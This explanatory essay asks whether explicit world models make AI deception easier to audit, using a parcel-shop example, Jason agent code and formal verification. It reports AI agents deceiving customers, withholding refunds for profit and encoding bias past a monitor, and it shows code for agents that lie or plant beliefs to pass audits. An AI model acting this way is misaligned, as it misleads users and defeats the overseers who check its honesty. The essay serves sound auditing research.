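# Whether explicit world models would make AI deception easier to audit

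## What would it take to check an AI system for deception?

AI systems differ in how much of their inner workings people can read. Some store their beliefs, goals and plans as lists of statements, in terms whose meanings programmers have fixed. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, stores billions of unlabeled numbers adjusted during training. Either kind can give people false beliefs. A common view is that deception would be easier to catch in the readable kind, because an outsider could look up what the system believed when it made a statement. Critics reply that most of this readability is an illusion. Who is right depends partly on what a check for deception has to establish.

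Suppose an AI agent that answers customers' messages for an online shop tells a customer, "Your parcel has shipped," when the parcel is still in the warehouse. The warehouse software may have wrongly listed the parcel as shipped, and the agent passed the error on. Or the agent may have had the correct record and lied to keep the customer from cancelling. The message is the same in both cases, so reading it isn't enough to tell whether the agent made a mistake or lied.

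It can also be hard to tell whether a real agent is being deceptive or making a mistake. Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small shop, for a time told customers to send payments to a fake account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* lists this among its mistakes, along with an employee it had made up. In a simulated contest between shop agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, compared with $655 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unanswered refund emails could be an oversight, so they don't show a motive on their own. The evidence of motive came from Opus 5's reasoning. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it reasoned in one run that ignoring the emails would save money and that there was no clear penalty.

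*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two coin flips control what a machine says. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time the result is a crime and a cover-up, but no part of the machine selected the cover-up for its effect on anybody. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies two language models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is true for one model and a lie for the other. To establish whether a system deceives, an auditor (someone other than the system who examines it) therefore needs to know what the system believed and what it was trying to bring about.

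### Lying, deceiving, and being wrong

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared several attempts to put this into logic and found one, by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues, that met all the conditions he had drawn from the philosophical literature:

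$$C_{ij}p \;\wedge\; B_i\neg p \;\wedge\; I_iB_jp$$

Under one definition, a speaker lies when they communicate a claim to a hearer, believe the claim is false, and intend the hearer to believe it. This definition doesn't require the claim to be false or the hearer to believe it. Philosophers still disagree about the intention condition, and *Lying and Deception* notes that several have recently denied that a lie requires an intention to deceive.

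Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. An attempt counts as deception only if the other person comes to hold the false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement, but a person can deceive by staying silent.

A speaker is honest when its assertions match its beliefs, and truthful when they match the facts. The parcel example shows how the four notions differ. In every row but the first, the agent wants the customer to think the parcel has left.

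| The agent's situation and reply | Truthful | Honest | Lie | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believes the parcel has left; says "shipped" | no | yes | no | no |
| Knows it has not left; says "shipped"; the customer believes it | no | no | yes | yes |
| Knows it has not left; says "shipped"; the customer checks and is not fooled | no | no | yes | no |
| Believes it has not left, but it has; says "shipped" | yes | no | yes | no |
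| Never looked, has no belief; says "shipped" of a parcel that has not left; the customer believes it | no | no | no | yes |
| Knows it has not left; says "We printed your label this morning", which is true; the customer concludes that it has left | yes | yes | no | yes |

Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call the unchecked answer in the fifth row "bullshit". The printed label may be the most difficult case for an auditor, because neither a fact-checker nor a lie detector would flag it. Such cases are not unusual. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports on a game character built to deceive players. 95.8% of its deception worked by misdirection, through true statements and selective framing, rather than by fabrication.

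### A definition that an experimenter can test

Talk of a machine's "beliefs" and "intentions" makes many researchers uneasy, and for an audit the words need a meaning that someone can test. Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). As Starace and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

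1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

With $I_S(D_T)$ for "S intentionally causes T's decision" and $B$ for belief, that is

$$I_S(D_T) \;\wedge\; B_T\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_S\varphi$$

The last term requires only that S lack the belief, so the agent that never looked can count as a deceiver. No term requires a statement, so the printed label counts too. At least as restated, the terms also don't require that T got the false belief from S. Heidenreich lists a condition that would close this gap: the deceiver supplies the evidence from which the target draws the wrong conclusion.

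On this account, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it observes that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. If $d$ is what the agent does, and $d_{\varphi}$ and $d_{\neg\varphi}$ are what it would do on observing φ or its opposite, then belief in φ means $d = d_{\varphi}$ and $d_{\varphi} \neq d_{\neg\varphi}$. For example, if the shop agent writes "shipped" whatever the warehouse record shows, but books a courier only for parcels still in the warehouse, an observer can't tell what it believes from the message but can tell from the booking. An agent cannot believe both φ and its opposite under this definition, because $d$ would have to equal both $d_{\varphi}$ and $d_{\neg\varphi}$, which are different. An observer also cannot identify a belief that makes no difference to anything the agent does.

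The account of intention asks what the agent would have done had the effect been certain anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work this out in detail. Alice waters her plants. If they were sure to grow regardless, she would not bother, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Had the car been doomed anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so destroying it was a side effect. Formally, an agent following policy π intends the outcomes Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

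$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does, and the right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y were the same as under π. A further clause excludes anything unnecessary from Y and W, such as Alice's car.

In the parcel example, suppose a kept order is worth 10 to the agent and an accurate answer is worth 1. Writing "shipped" keeps the order and earns 10, while writing "not yet" loses the order and earns only 1. If the customer's decision were fixed so that the order stood whatever the agent wrote, "not yet" would earn 11 and "shipped" would still earn 10. The inequality therefore holds, which means the agent intended the customer's decision. An honest salesman also intends his customers' decisions, so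 the definition of deception needs the conditions on belief too.

An auditor rarely knows the agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which the auditor fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. But the test can give wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it, which would imply that it had intended to teach the user bomb-making. Perhaps the extra sentence made it clear to the model what the text was about, or perhaps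 it changed which goal the model put first. The behavioural version is provably equivalent to the original only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its surroundings and switches policy only for a strict gain. It is unclear how closely a language model fits that description.

Some researchers prefer to define deception without referring to intention. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's and acts reasonably on it, and that action benefits or could benefit the sender. To distinguish deception from hallucination, a language model's unintended fabrication, they look for falsehoods that recur, become more likely when they bring the sender more benefit, and demonstrably change what the receiver does. This is easier to measure, but it saves the auditor little work because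 the definition still depends on what the sender believes.

### Four tasks for an auditor

These definitions leave an auditor with four things to do:

1. find what the system believes;
2. find what it is trying to bring about;
3. compare both with what it says;
4. show that nothing relevant lies outside the part examined.

Asking an AI system what it believes is a poor way to find out, because it may lie or may have no settled belief to report. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a language model is told to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply "DONE". If an experimenter replays the game with all randomness switched off until the final question, the model is in the same state each time it reaches that question. If it then names 7 in one run and 4 in another, it had not settled on either number beforehand. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for ascribing a belief to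 a model, all of them indirect: the conversation itself contains clear evidence for the statement, the model affirms it once the experimenter removes a pressure to deny it, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

A system's aims are even harder to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is visibly sceptical, the second explanation is probably right. Researchers have also trained a language model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and it seems unlikely that the model is trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues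 conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that without such examples they can't tell how well a detector works.

The comparison is easy for a plain falsehood. For the printed label, the auditor also has to work out what the customer would infer and whether the agent was counting on that inference.

The easiest requirement to forget is that nothing should lie outside the part being examined. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summaries. The model came to describe applicants of disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, so the information still reached the second copy even though the monitor worked as designed.

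### What counts as explicit

An explicit world model is a separate component of an AI system that stores what the system takes to be true and how it predicts the world will change. Each part of the model has a stated meaning. Four kinds of architecture fit this definition to different degrees.

In a hand-written symbolic agent, programmers choose the symbols and write the rules. The main example is the BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its world model is fully explicit. A symbolic model learned from data can take the same form, such as a set of rules or a diagram of causes and effects, but an algorithm produced some or all of its content. It is explicit to the extent that its parts have stated meanings, and the accuracy of those meanings depends on the data and the algorithm.

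A learned latent world model is a trained component that predicts what happens next, expressing its predictions in internal numbers that have no assigned meaning. Because it is separate but not explicit, an auditor knows where to look but not how to read what is there. In an end-to-end network, engineers train the whole path from input to output together, and no part is designated to hold beliefs or goals. Auditors can still search for them, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as "this statement is false" from a network's internal activity. Real systems often combine several of these kinds, so an explicit model may feed a component that is not explicit, and checking the whole system may take more than checking its most readable part.

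The case for explicit models is that an auditor can read an agent's beliefs and intentions instead of inferring them. Suppose the shop agent keeps a list of the statements it treats as true. If the list contains "parcel 17 has not shipped" when the agent writes "shipped", the auditor has found the discrepancy. The agent's current intention is recorded too, so the auditor doesn't need experiments to infer it. Ward and colleagues observe that belief-desire-intention (BDI) frameworks usually include intention as a basic component. They consider this a drawback for their own purpose, which is to assess systems that learned from data and have no such component. If a short program governs how beliefs and intentions produce the agent's words, it may even be possible to prove that nothing else can produce them.

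Critics argue that an explicit model only moves the opacity elsewhere, into the meaning of its symbols, its size, the perception that feeds it, or the language that comes out. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the habit of calling simple linear models interpretable and deep networks not. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* goes further and rejects the common belief that models built from logic, probability or causality are easier to understand than neural networks. Its example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement. People who see the diagram feel they understand it, but critics ask how much of that feeling comes from the English words in the boxes. Likewise, an auditor who finds "shipped" in the shop agent's list has learned little until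 somebody establishes whether the agent puts it there when a lorry leaves the yard or when a printer produces a label.

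## What does a lie look like inside an agent with explicit beliefs and intentions?

BDI agents, the main example of the readable kind, are based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want both to go to the cinema and to stay at home. Once they decide on the cinema, they stop weighing the two, work out which bus to catch, and turn down anything that would conflict with going. This saves people, who have limited time to think, from constantly reconsidering everything.

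The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later wrote logics of belief, desire and intention, then simplified them heavily so a computer could run them. Only the beliefs stayed as explicit statements. A desire became an event that triggers a ready-made plan, and an intention became the stack of plans that the program is partway through. Rao's language AgentSpeak (1996) follows this pattern. It existed only on paper at first, and Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini developed Jason, a working and extended version. An auditor who inspects an intention in a Jason agent therefore sees something like a partly completed list of steps.

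### One reasoning cycle

Here is the dishonest shop agent as a Jason program. Capital letters are variables, `!` marks a goal, and `+` marks the arrival of a new belief or goal. The condition for using a plan follows the colon, and its steps follow the arrow.

```
+asked(P)[source(C)]                 // when customer C asks about parcel P,
   <- !keep_order(C, P).             // adopt the goal of keeping C's order

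+!keep_order(C, P) : shipped(P)      // if the belief base has shipped(P),
   <- .send(C, tell, shipped(P)).    // tell C so

+!keep_order(C, P) : not shipped(P)  // if it does not,
   <- .print("Answering ", C);       // write a line in the log
      .send(C, tell, shipped(P)).    // and tell C the same thing anyway
```

These three plans are the agent's plan library. Suppose a customer called Ana asks about parcel 17, which is still on a shelf. Following the cycle in Jason's own tutorial, the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) goes through these steps:

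1. **Percepts.** The warehouse software hands over `label_printed(17)` but not `shipped(17)`. Ana's question is waiting in the mailbox.
2. **Belief update.** The interpreter adds `label_printed(17)` and `asked(17)` to the belief base and tags each with its source.
3. **Event.** Every new belief creates an event. No plan responds to the label, so the event that matters is `+asked(17)`.
4. **Plan selection.** The interpreter looks for a plan that responds to this event and whose condition holds. It finds the one at the top.
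5. **Intention.** It fills in `ana` and `17` and commits the agent to the plan.
6. **Action.** It carries out one step, which here is to adopt the goal `keep_order(ana,17)`. That creates a new event.

In the next cycle, two plans match the goal. The honest one requires `shipped(17)`, which is not among the agent's beliefs, so the interpreter picks the other, puts it on top of the existing intention and writes the log line. In the cycle after that, it sends Ana the message.

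### What the auditor finds

Jason comes with a tool called the Mind Inspector, and according to Jason's FAQ a single setting makes it save the agent's mental state to a file at every cycle. Stripped down, the file from just before the message goes out would contain this:

```
Beliefs     label_printed(17)[source(percept)]
            asked(17)[source(ana)]

Intention   keep_order(ana,17)   next step: .send(ana,tell,shipped(17))
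            asked(17)            waiting for keep_order(ana,17)
```

The agent is about to assert something that is not among its beliefs, and the auditor can see this before Ana gets the message. If the warehouse software had wrongly listed the parcel as shipped, the belief base would have contained `shipped(17)[source(percept)]` and the honest plan would have run. The auditor can therefore use the file to tell a mistake from a dishonest answer, even though Ana gets the same words in both cases.

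Once the agent has sent the deceptive message, its intention has no steps left and disappears. An auditor who looks only at the final state finds some beliefs and no sign of a plan, so the audit requires a record of the agent's state at each cycle.

The missing belief is also ambiguous, because Jason has two kinds of negation. The condition `not shipped(17)` holds whenever the agent can't find or derive `shipped(17)`, while `~shipped(17)` is an explicit belief that the parcel has not shipped. Ana's agent has neither `shipped(17)` nor `~shipped(17)`. If the warehouse software reports every departure immediately, the lack of a report means that the parcel is still there, but if it reports departures overnight, the lack of a report means very little. The auditor has to know when the software reports departures to determine whether the agent lied.

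### Four kinds of dishonesty in logic

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) define this difference exactly in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*. They write $B_a\sigma$ for "a believes σ", $I_a\sigma$ for "a intends σ" and $C_{ab}\sigma$ for "a communicates σ to b".

| Act | Definition | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | $C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\neg\sigma \wedge I_aB_b\sigma$ | Believes the parcel has not left; says "shipped" so that Ana believes it |
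| Bullshit | $C_{ab}\sigma \wedge \neg B_a\sigma \wedge \neg B_a\neg\sigma$ | Has no belief either way; says "shipped" |
| Withholding | $\neg C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge I_a\neg B_b\sigma$ | Believes there is a delay; stays silent so that Ana does not find out |

A half-truth takes more writing down. The speaker a says something it believes, σ, so that the hearer b will infer something the speaker disbelieves, δ:

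$$C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge I_aB_b\sigma \;\wedge\; \neg B_aB_b\delta \wedge B_aB_b(\sigma \supset \delta) \;\wedge\; B_a\neg\delta \wedge \neg C_{ab}\neg\delta \wedge I_aB_b\delta$$

In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He does, but his employer is nearly bankrupt. He expects her to conclude that his income is secure, and he doesn't correct her.

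These definitions work well for auditing plain statements. Sakama and colleagues prove that if a speaker says σ and intends the hearer to believe it, the statement must be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. To find out which, the auditor looks up σ in the agent's belief base. The agent was sincere if σ is there, lied if its negation is there, and was bullshitting if neither is. None of the four kinds of dishonesty depends on what the hearer ends up believing, so all the evidence should be inside the agent.

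A running program doesn't guarantee everything the logic does, though. In the logic, an agent cannot believe both σ and its negation. Jason leaves it to the programmer to prevent this, so a belief base can contain both `shipped(17)` and `~shipped(17)`, and the lookup then returns both "sincere" and "lie". In the logic, a liar also believes that it is lying. A Jason agent has no such belief unless somebody programs it in, so an auditor can't count on finding one in the files.

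Worse, a Jason plan can change the agent's own beliefs. A designer who wanted clean files could write this:

```
+!keep_order(C, P) : not shipped(P)
   <- +shipped(P);                   // start believing that P has left
      .send(C, tell, shipped(P));    // say so, "sincerely"
      -shipped(P).                   // stop believing it
```

When the agent sends the message, it believes what it says. Sakama and colleagues show that an agent cannot consistently lie to itself if it has what they call a rational balance between belief and intention, which roughly means that it doesn't intend to lose beliefs it holds. Jason will still run the plan without raising an error. The auditor can catch the lie because the history shows the belief being added and removed, with the agent itself as its source. But this requires checking where each belief came from, as well as comparing beliefs with messages.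 Another agent could also plant the same belief, because Jason adds the content of `tell` messages to the receiver's belief base by default. The source tag would then name the other agent.

The agent's records don't quite meet the intention part of the definition either. It requires the agent to intend that Ana believe the parcel has left, but the recorded goal is to keep her order. An auditor could fairly argue that `tell` implies the missing intention. Sakama and colleagues have a separate definition for lies told with a further objective, which fits the shop better. For example, a woman who tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes her, as long as he believes that she can't talk. This definition requires her to believe that her words would lead him to the conclusion she wants, rather than to intend that he believe them. She therefore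 needs beliefs about how he thinks.

### Giving the agent a model of its hearer

In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) programmed a car dealer agent that could lie to, bullshit and deceive a buyer. According to *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019), that agent operated with complete certainty and did not simulate the buyer's mind to find the best way to deceive. The 2019 paper added this simulation, along with uncertainty about whether the simulation was right.

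The dealer is called Donald and the buyer Ivan. Donald's beliefs about Ivan are ordinary entries in its belief base. For instance, `believes(ivan, inference(buy(bmw), safe(bmw)))` means that Ivan would conclude that it should buy the BMW if it believed the car was safe. Donald believes that the car is not safe and wants Ivan to conclude that it should buy. When Ivan asks about safety, Donald tries out each possible answer ψ by adding it to its model of Ivan's mind and checking whether the desired conclusion φ follows:

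$$\text{ToM}_{\text{Ivan}} \cup \{\psi\} \models \varphi$$

Answering "safe" leads to a sale, while "not safe" doesn't. Donald then estimates its chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in it, its own communicative skill and its confidence in its model of Ivan. With 0.8 for each, the estimate is about 0.51. A "reckless" Donald attempts deception when the estimate is at least 0.25, so it says the car is safe. Ivan is "sceptical" and believes only answers it trusts to at least 0.75. Its trust in Donald is 0.8, so it believes the answer and decides to buy.

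This agent is easy to audit because the false statement, the belief that it is false, the desire to make Ivan buy and the reasoning that connects them are all written down.

The model can also produce a false belief after Donald has given up on deceiving Ivan. If Ivan's trust is lowered to 0.4, the estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26. A "cautious" Donald, which needs an estimate of 0.75 to attempt deception, answers truthfully instead. But Ivan distrusts the answer, believes the opposite, and reaches the false conclusion that Donald wanted. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", though it is not deception by the definition in the previous section, because Donald had dropped the attempt. Yet the desire to mislead Ivan remains in Donald's state throughout. An auditor who treated such a desire as proof of deception would wrongly accuse an agent that had told the truth,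 so auditors need Bratman's distinction between wanting something and being committed to it.

Some of what matters is also outside the belief base. Whether Donald goes ahead depends on a function that compares the estimate with Donald's threshold, and the paper deliberately leaves open how an agent should arrive at the figures for trust, skill and confidence. Jason also lets programmers write their own "internal actions" in Java, a general-purpose language, and plans call these actions by name. An auditor who finds `shop.reply(ana,17)` as the next step sees the name the programmer chose, but has to read the Java code to find out what the action does.

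### The truthful answer that misleads

Now replace the shop agent's lying plan with this one:

```
+!keep_order(C, P) : label_printed(P) & not shipped(P)
   <- .send(C, tell, label_printed(P)).
```

This is the printed-label example from the previous section, in which Ana concludes that her parcel is on its way. The auditor finds `label_printed(17)` in the belief base and classifies the message as sincere.

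Sakama and colleagues propose maxims for dishonest agents, one of which is never to lie, bullshit or withhold information when a half-truth would work. They reason that an agent telling a half-truth at least says something it believes. That may be morally right, but an agent that followed the maxim would choose the form of dishonesty that is hardest to find by comparing its words with its beliefs.

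To find it, the auditor needs the agent's beliefs about Ana. Suppose the designer had borrowed Sarkadi and colleagues' way of writing them down:

```
+!believes(C, shipped(P))            // goal: C believes that P has left
   : ~shipped(P) & label_printed(P)  // P has not left, but it has a label,
     & believes(C, inference(shipped(P), label_printed(P)))
                                     // and C would infer one from the other
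   <- .send(C, tell, label_printed(P)).
```

If this plan runs for Ana, every clause of the half-truth matches something in the agent's state or messages. The agent believes that the label exists and that the parcel has not left. It believes that Ana would infer from the label that the parcel has left, and it has no entry for her already believing this. Its goal is for her to believe that the parcel has left, and it never sends her `~shipped(17)`. The auditor can also delete the entry about Ana's inference, in which case the plan's condition fails and the agent doesn't send the message. That would show that the agent sends the message because of what it expects her to conclude.

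Donald's model of Ivan contained one relevant fact, which somebody had typed in. Real customers draw many different conclusions from a shop's messages, and few designers would bother to list them.

### Who deceives when the designer wrote the plan?

The earlier short plan contains no beliefs about Ana, and Sarkadi and colleagues make a model of the target's mind a precondition for deception. An agent without one could not have worked out what its answer would do, so they don't count the resulting false belief as the product of a deceptive interaction. The plan also doesn't meet the definition of a half-truth, because nothing in the agent's state matches the clauses about what the hearer would infer. It fails the behavioural test of intention from the previous section too, because it never checks whether Ana might cancel, and the agent would send her the same message if her order were already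 safe.

Ana is still wrong about her parcel, and someone may have intended that. If the designer knew that parcels often sit in the warehouse for days after the label is ready, expected customers to draw the wrong conclusion, and chose the wording for that reason, then the designer is the one deceiving her, using the agent as they might use a misleading form letter.

None of this is in the agent's files. An auditor can read the plan there, but a shop that simply reported its latest action on each parcel could have written the same plan in good faith. To tell the two shops apart, the auditor would need evidence from outside the agent, such as emails in which the staff discussed the wording, or what they did after customers complained. If auditors read only the agent's beliefs and intentions, a designer who wants misleading answers is better off writing them by hand than building an agent that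 can work them out.

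## What can formal verification prove about such an agent's honesty?

The Mind Inspector's files cover only past runs. A shop agent could answer a thousand customers honestly and lie to the next because the warehouse software reported an unusual combination of events. Formal verification tries to rule this out beforehand by proving that a statement holds on every possible run of the agent.

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compares three ways to examine an agent program. Testing is fast but covers only the cases someone thought to try. Theorem proving covers every case, though at the time it took experts a lot of manual work. Model checking also covers every case, and does so automatically by searching all the states the system can reach for a violation of a specification. If the search finds a violation, it reports the run that led there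 as a counterexample, and if it finishes without finding one, the specification holds. The drawback is the computing time and memory this takes.

Most model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, so an error in the description can make the result worthless. A program model checker runs the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built, does this for BDI agents. It uses a version of Java's virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs) that can return to an earlier point in a run. Wherever a run could continue in more than one way, such as when a percept may or may not arrive, AJPF follows one branch to its end, then goes back and follows the next. As Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, AJPF also checks the agent's data after every step for the beliefs, goals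 and intentions named in the specification, and labels the state with those it finds.

AJPF is most efficient on interpreters built with its own toolkit, so an auditor checking a Jason program would probably use one of those instead of Jason's own interpreter. Small differences between interpreters for the same language can matter, even though the interpreters should in theory behave alike. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues point out in *CAN-verify* that Gwendolen, the BDI language in most AJPF studies, always takes the first plan whose condition holds, while the definitions of such languages usually allow any applicable plan. A proof about an agent that always takes the first applicable plan therefore doesn't cover an agent that might take another.

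### Writing a specification

AJPF's specification language combines temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, with operators for the agent's mental state:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{B}_a f$ | agent a believes f |
| $\mathbf{G}_a f$ | a has the goal f |
| $\mathbf{I}_a f$ | a has the goal f and has chosen a plan for it |
| $\mathbf{A}_a f$ | the latest action to change the environment was f, by a |
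| $\mathbf{P}(f)$ | f is a percept that currently holds in the environment |
| $\Box\varphi$ | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| $\Diamond\varphi$ | φ holds now or at some later moment |

For example, $\Box(\mathbf{B}_{shop}\,asked(17) \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathbf{I}_{shop}\,keep\_order(ana,17))$ means that whenever the shop agent believes somebody has asked about parcel 17, it will at some point intend to keep Ana's order.

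The *f* in these formulas has to be a single plain statement, so the belief and intention operators can't be nested. An auditor can't write "a intends that b believe f" as $\mathbf{I}_a\mathbf{B}_b f$, which the definition of a lie requires.

### Beliefs in place of facts

The usual safety specification is $\Box\neg bad$: nothing bad ever happens. To prove it for a robot, somebody has to model the robot's surroundings, and the assumptions that go into the model are easy to lose sight of. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace it with a statement about the agent alone:

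$$\Box\neg bad \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\neg bad$$

They paraphrase the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, that would be $\Box\neg\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,bad$, the form Dennis, Fisher and Webster use. The difference matters for an audit because an agent with no beliefs satisfies $\Box\neg\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,bad$ but fails $\Box\mathbf{B}_{agent}\neg bad$. Likewise, a shop agent that never looked up a parcel would never believe that it was misleading anyone.

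The agent still needs percepts, and the checker supplies every combination of them. In the satellite and cruise control systems that Dennis and colleagues checked, separate code turns sensor readings into statements, so they could get the list of possible percepts from that code. Some combinations make little physical sense. In the cruise control system, for instance, the driver could be braking and accelerating at once. Including such combinations is cautious, since a broken sensor might report them.

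Dennis and colleagues' search-and-rescue robot looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has been to every square. This result covers only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays put. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

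A proof of this kind therefore covers the agent's choices given its beliefs, for any sequence of the listed inputs. In the satellite study it also assumes that:

- the list of percepts and messages is complete;
- percepts change only when the agent acts, and reasoning takes no time;
- no unknown or malicious agent sends messages, and none get corrupted.

Verifying the agent's program does not show whether its percepts are correct. If a sensor's failure rate is known, an auditor can at least include it in the calculations. Dennis, Fisher and Webster exported a drone's program from AJPF to Prism, a model checker that handles probabilities. With a radar that worked 90% of the time, the drone evaded 90% of possible collisions.

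### Checking the parcel agent

The honesty requirement for the shop agent is that whenever it asserts something, it believes it. For Ana and parcel 17, this becomes

$$\Box\big(\mathbf{A}_{shop}\,send(ana, shipped(17)) \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{shop}\,shipped(17)\big)$$

with one such formula for every customer and every statement the agent can make, since the language has no way to write "for all". AJPF's $\mathbf{A}$ stays true until the next action, so a change in the records after an honest message could count as a violation. The check below, which is small enough to do by hand, looks only at the moment of sending.

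Suppose the warehouse software can report three things about the parcel: that it has a label, that it has a courier booking, and that it has shipped. Each may be present or absent in any cycle. The dishonest program from the previous section fails on this run, among others:

| Cycle | Percepts | What the agent does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | label | Gets Ana's question; adopts the goal of keeping her order | holds |
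| 2 | label | Picks the plan for `not shipped(17)`; writes the log line | holds |
| 3 | label | Sends Ana `shipped(17)` | violated |

An agent misled by a wrong warehouse record would pass, as it should, because it would believe its own message.

To repair the program, a programmer might hand questions about unshipped parcels to a human clerk, and write a log line before each reply for the sake of consistency:

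```
+!keep_order(C, P) : shipped(P)
   <- .print("Answering ", C);
      .send(C, tell, shipped(P)).

+!keep_order(C, P) : not shipped(P)
   <- .print("Answering ", C);
      .send(clerk, achieve, answer(C, P)).   // ask the clerk to reply
```

This looks honest, but it fails too. In cycle 2 the belief `shipped(17)` is there, so the agent picks the first plan and writes the log line. Before cycle 3 the warehouse corrects its records and the belief disappears. The agent then carries on with its plan and tells Ana something it has stopped believing. The version that passes sends the message first:

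```
+!keep_order(C, P) : shipped(P)
   <- .send(C, tell, shipped(P));
      .print("Answered ", C).
```

Now the agent tests the condition and sends the message in the same cycle, and no other plan sends `shipped(17)`, so the requirement holds on every path. This is true only while Ana is the only customer. With several, the interpreter might choose her plan and then work on another customer's question before sending, which would again leave a gap between the test and the message.

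An auditor could miss this bug by letting percepts change only when the agent acts on its environment, as in the satellite study, because writing a log line doesn't act on the environment. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, let the environment change in every reasoning cycle and found a similar bug. Their drone must not fly back to base in harsh weather, but the original design broke this rule when the weather worsened just after the drone had found what it was looking for. The researchers rewrote the drone's goals to account for the weather on the way home too, and the new design passed the check.

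The misleading truth also passes. When the agent answers with `label_printed(17)`, the corresponding formula requires it to believe that the label exists, which it does in every state where it sends the message. The proof is correct even though Ana is still wrong about her parcel. An agent that adds the belief `shipped(17)`, sends the message and then deletes the belief passes for a similar reason. An auditor who knew of that trick could replace $\mathbf{B}$ with $\mathbf{P}$, so that the statement has to be a current percept, but this would also fail agents that honestly infer something from their percepts.

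Could a better specification catch the half-truth? For the version of the agent that keeps a model of Ana, it could. That program writes its goal as a single statement, `believes(ana, shipped(17))`, which gets around the ban on nesting:

$$\Box\big(\mathbf{I}_{shop}\,believes(ana, shipped(17)) \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{shop}\,shipped(17)\big)$$

The formula requires that the agent intend Ana to believe the parcel has left only if the agent believes this itself. The agent with the model of Ana fails this requirement. The short plan that only sends the label message passes because it has no goal about her beliefs. The agent with the model would also pass if its programmer renamed the goal `reassure(ana,17)`, because the checker doesn't interpret the word `believes`.

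### How the number of states grows

Three yes-or-no percepts give $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs per cycle, so three cycles give $8^3 = 512$ histories. The dishonest program violates the requirement on the 128 histories in which the departure record is missing both when the agent picks its plan and when it sends the message. Ten cycles give about 1.07 billion histories.

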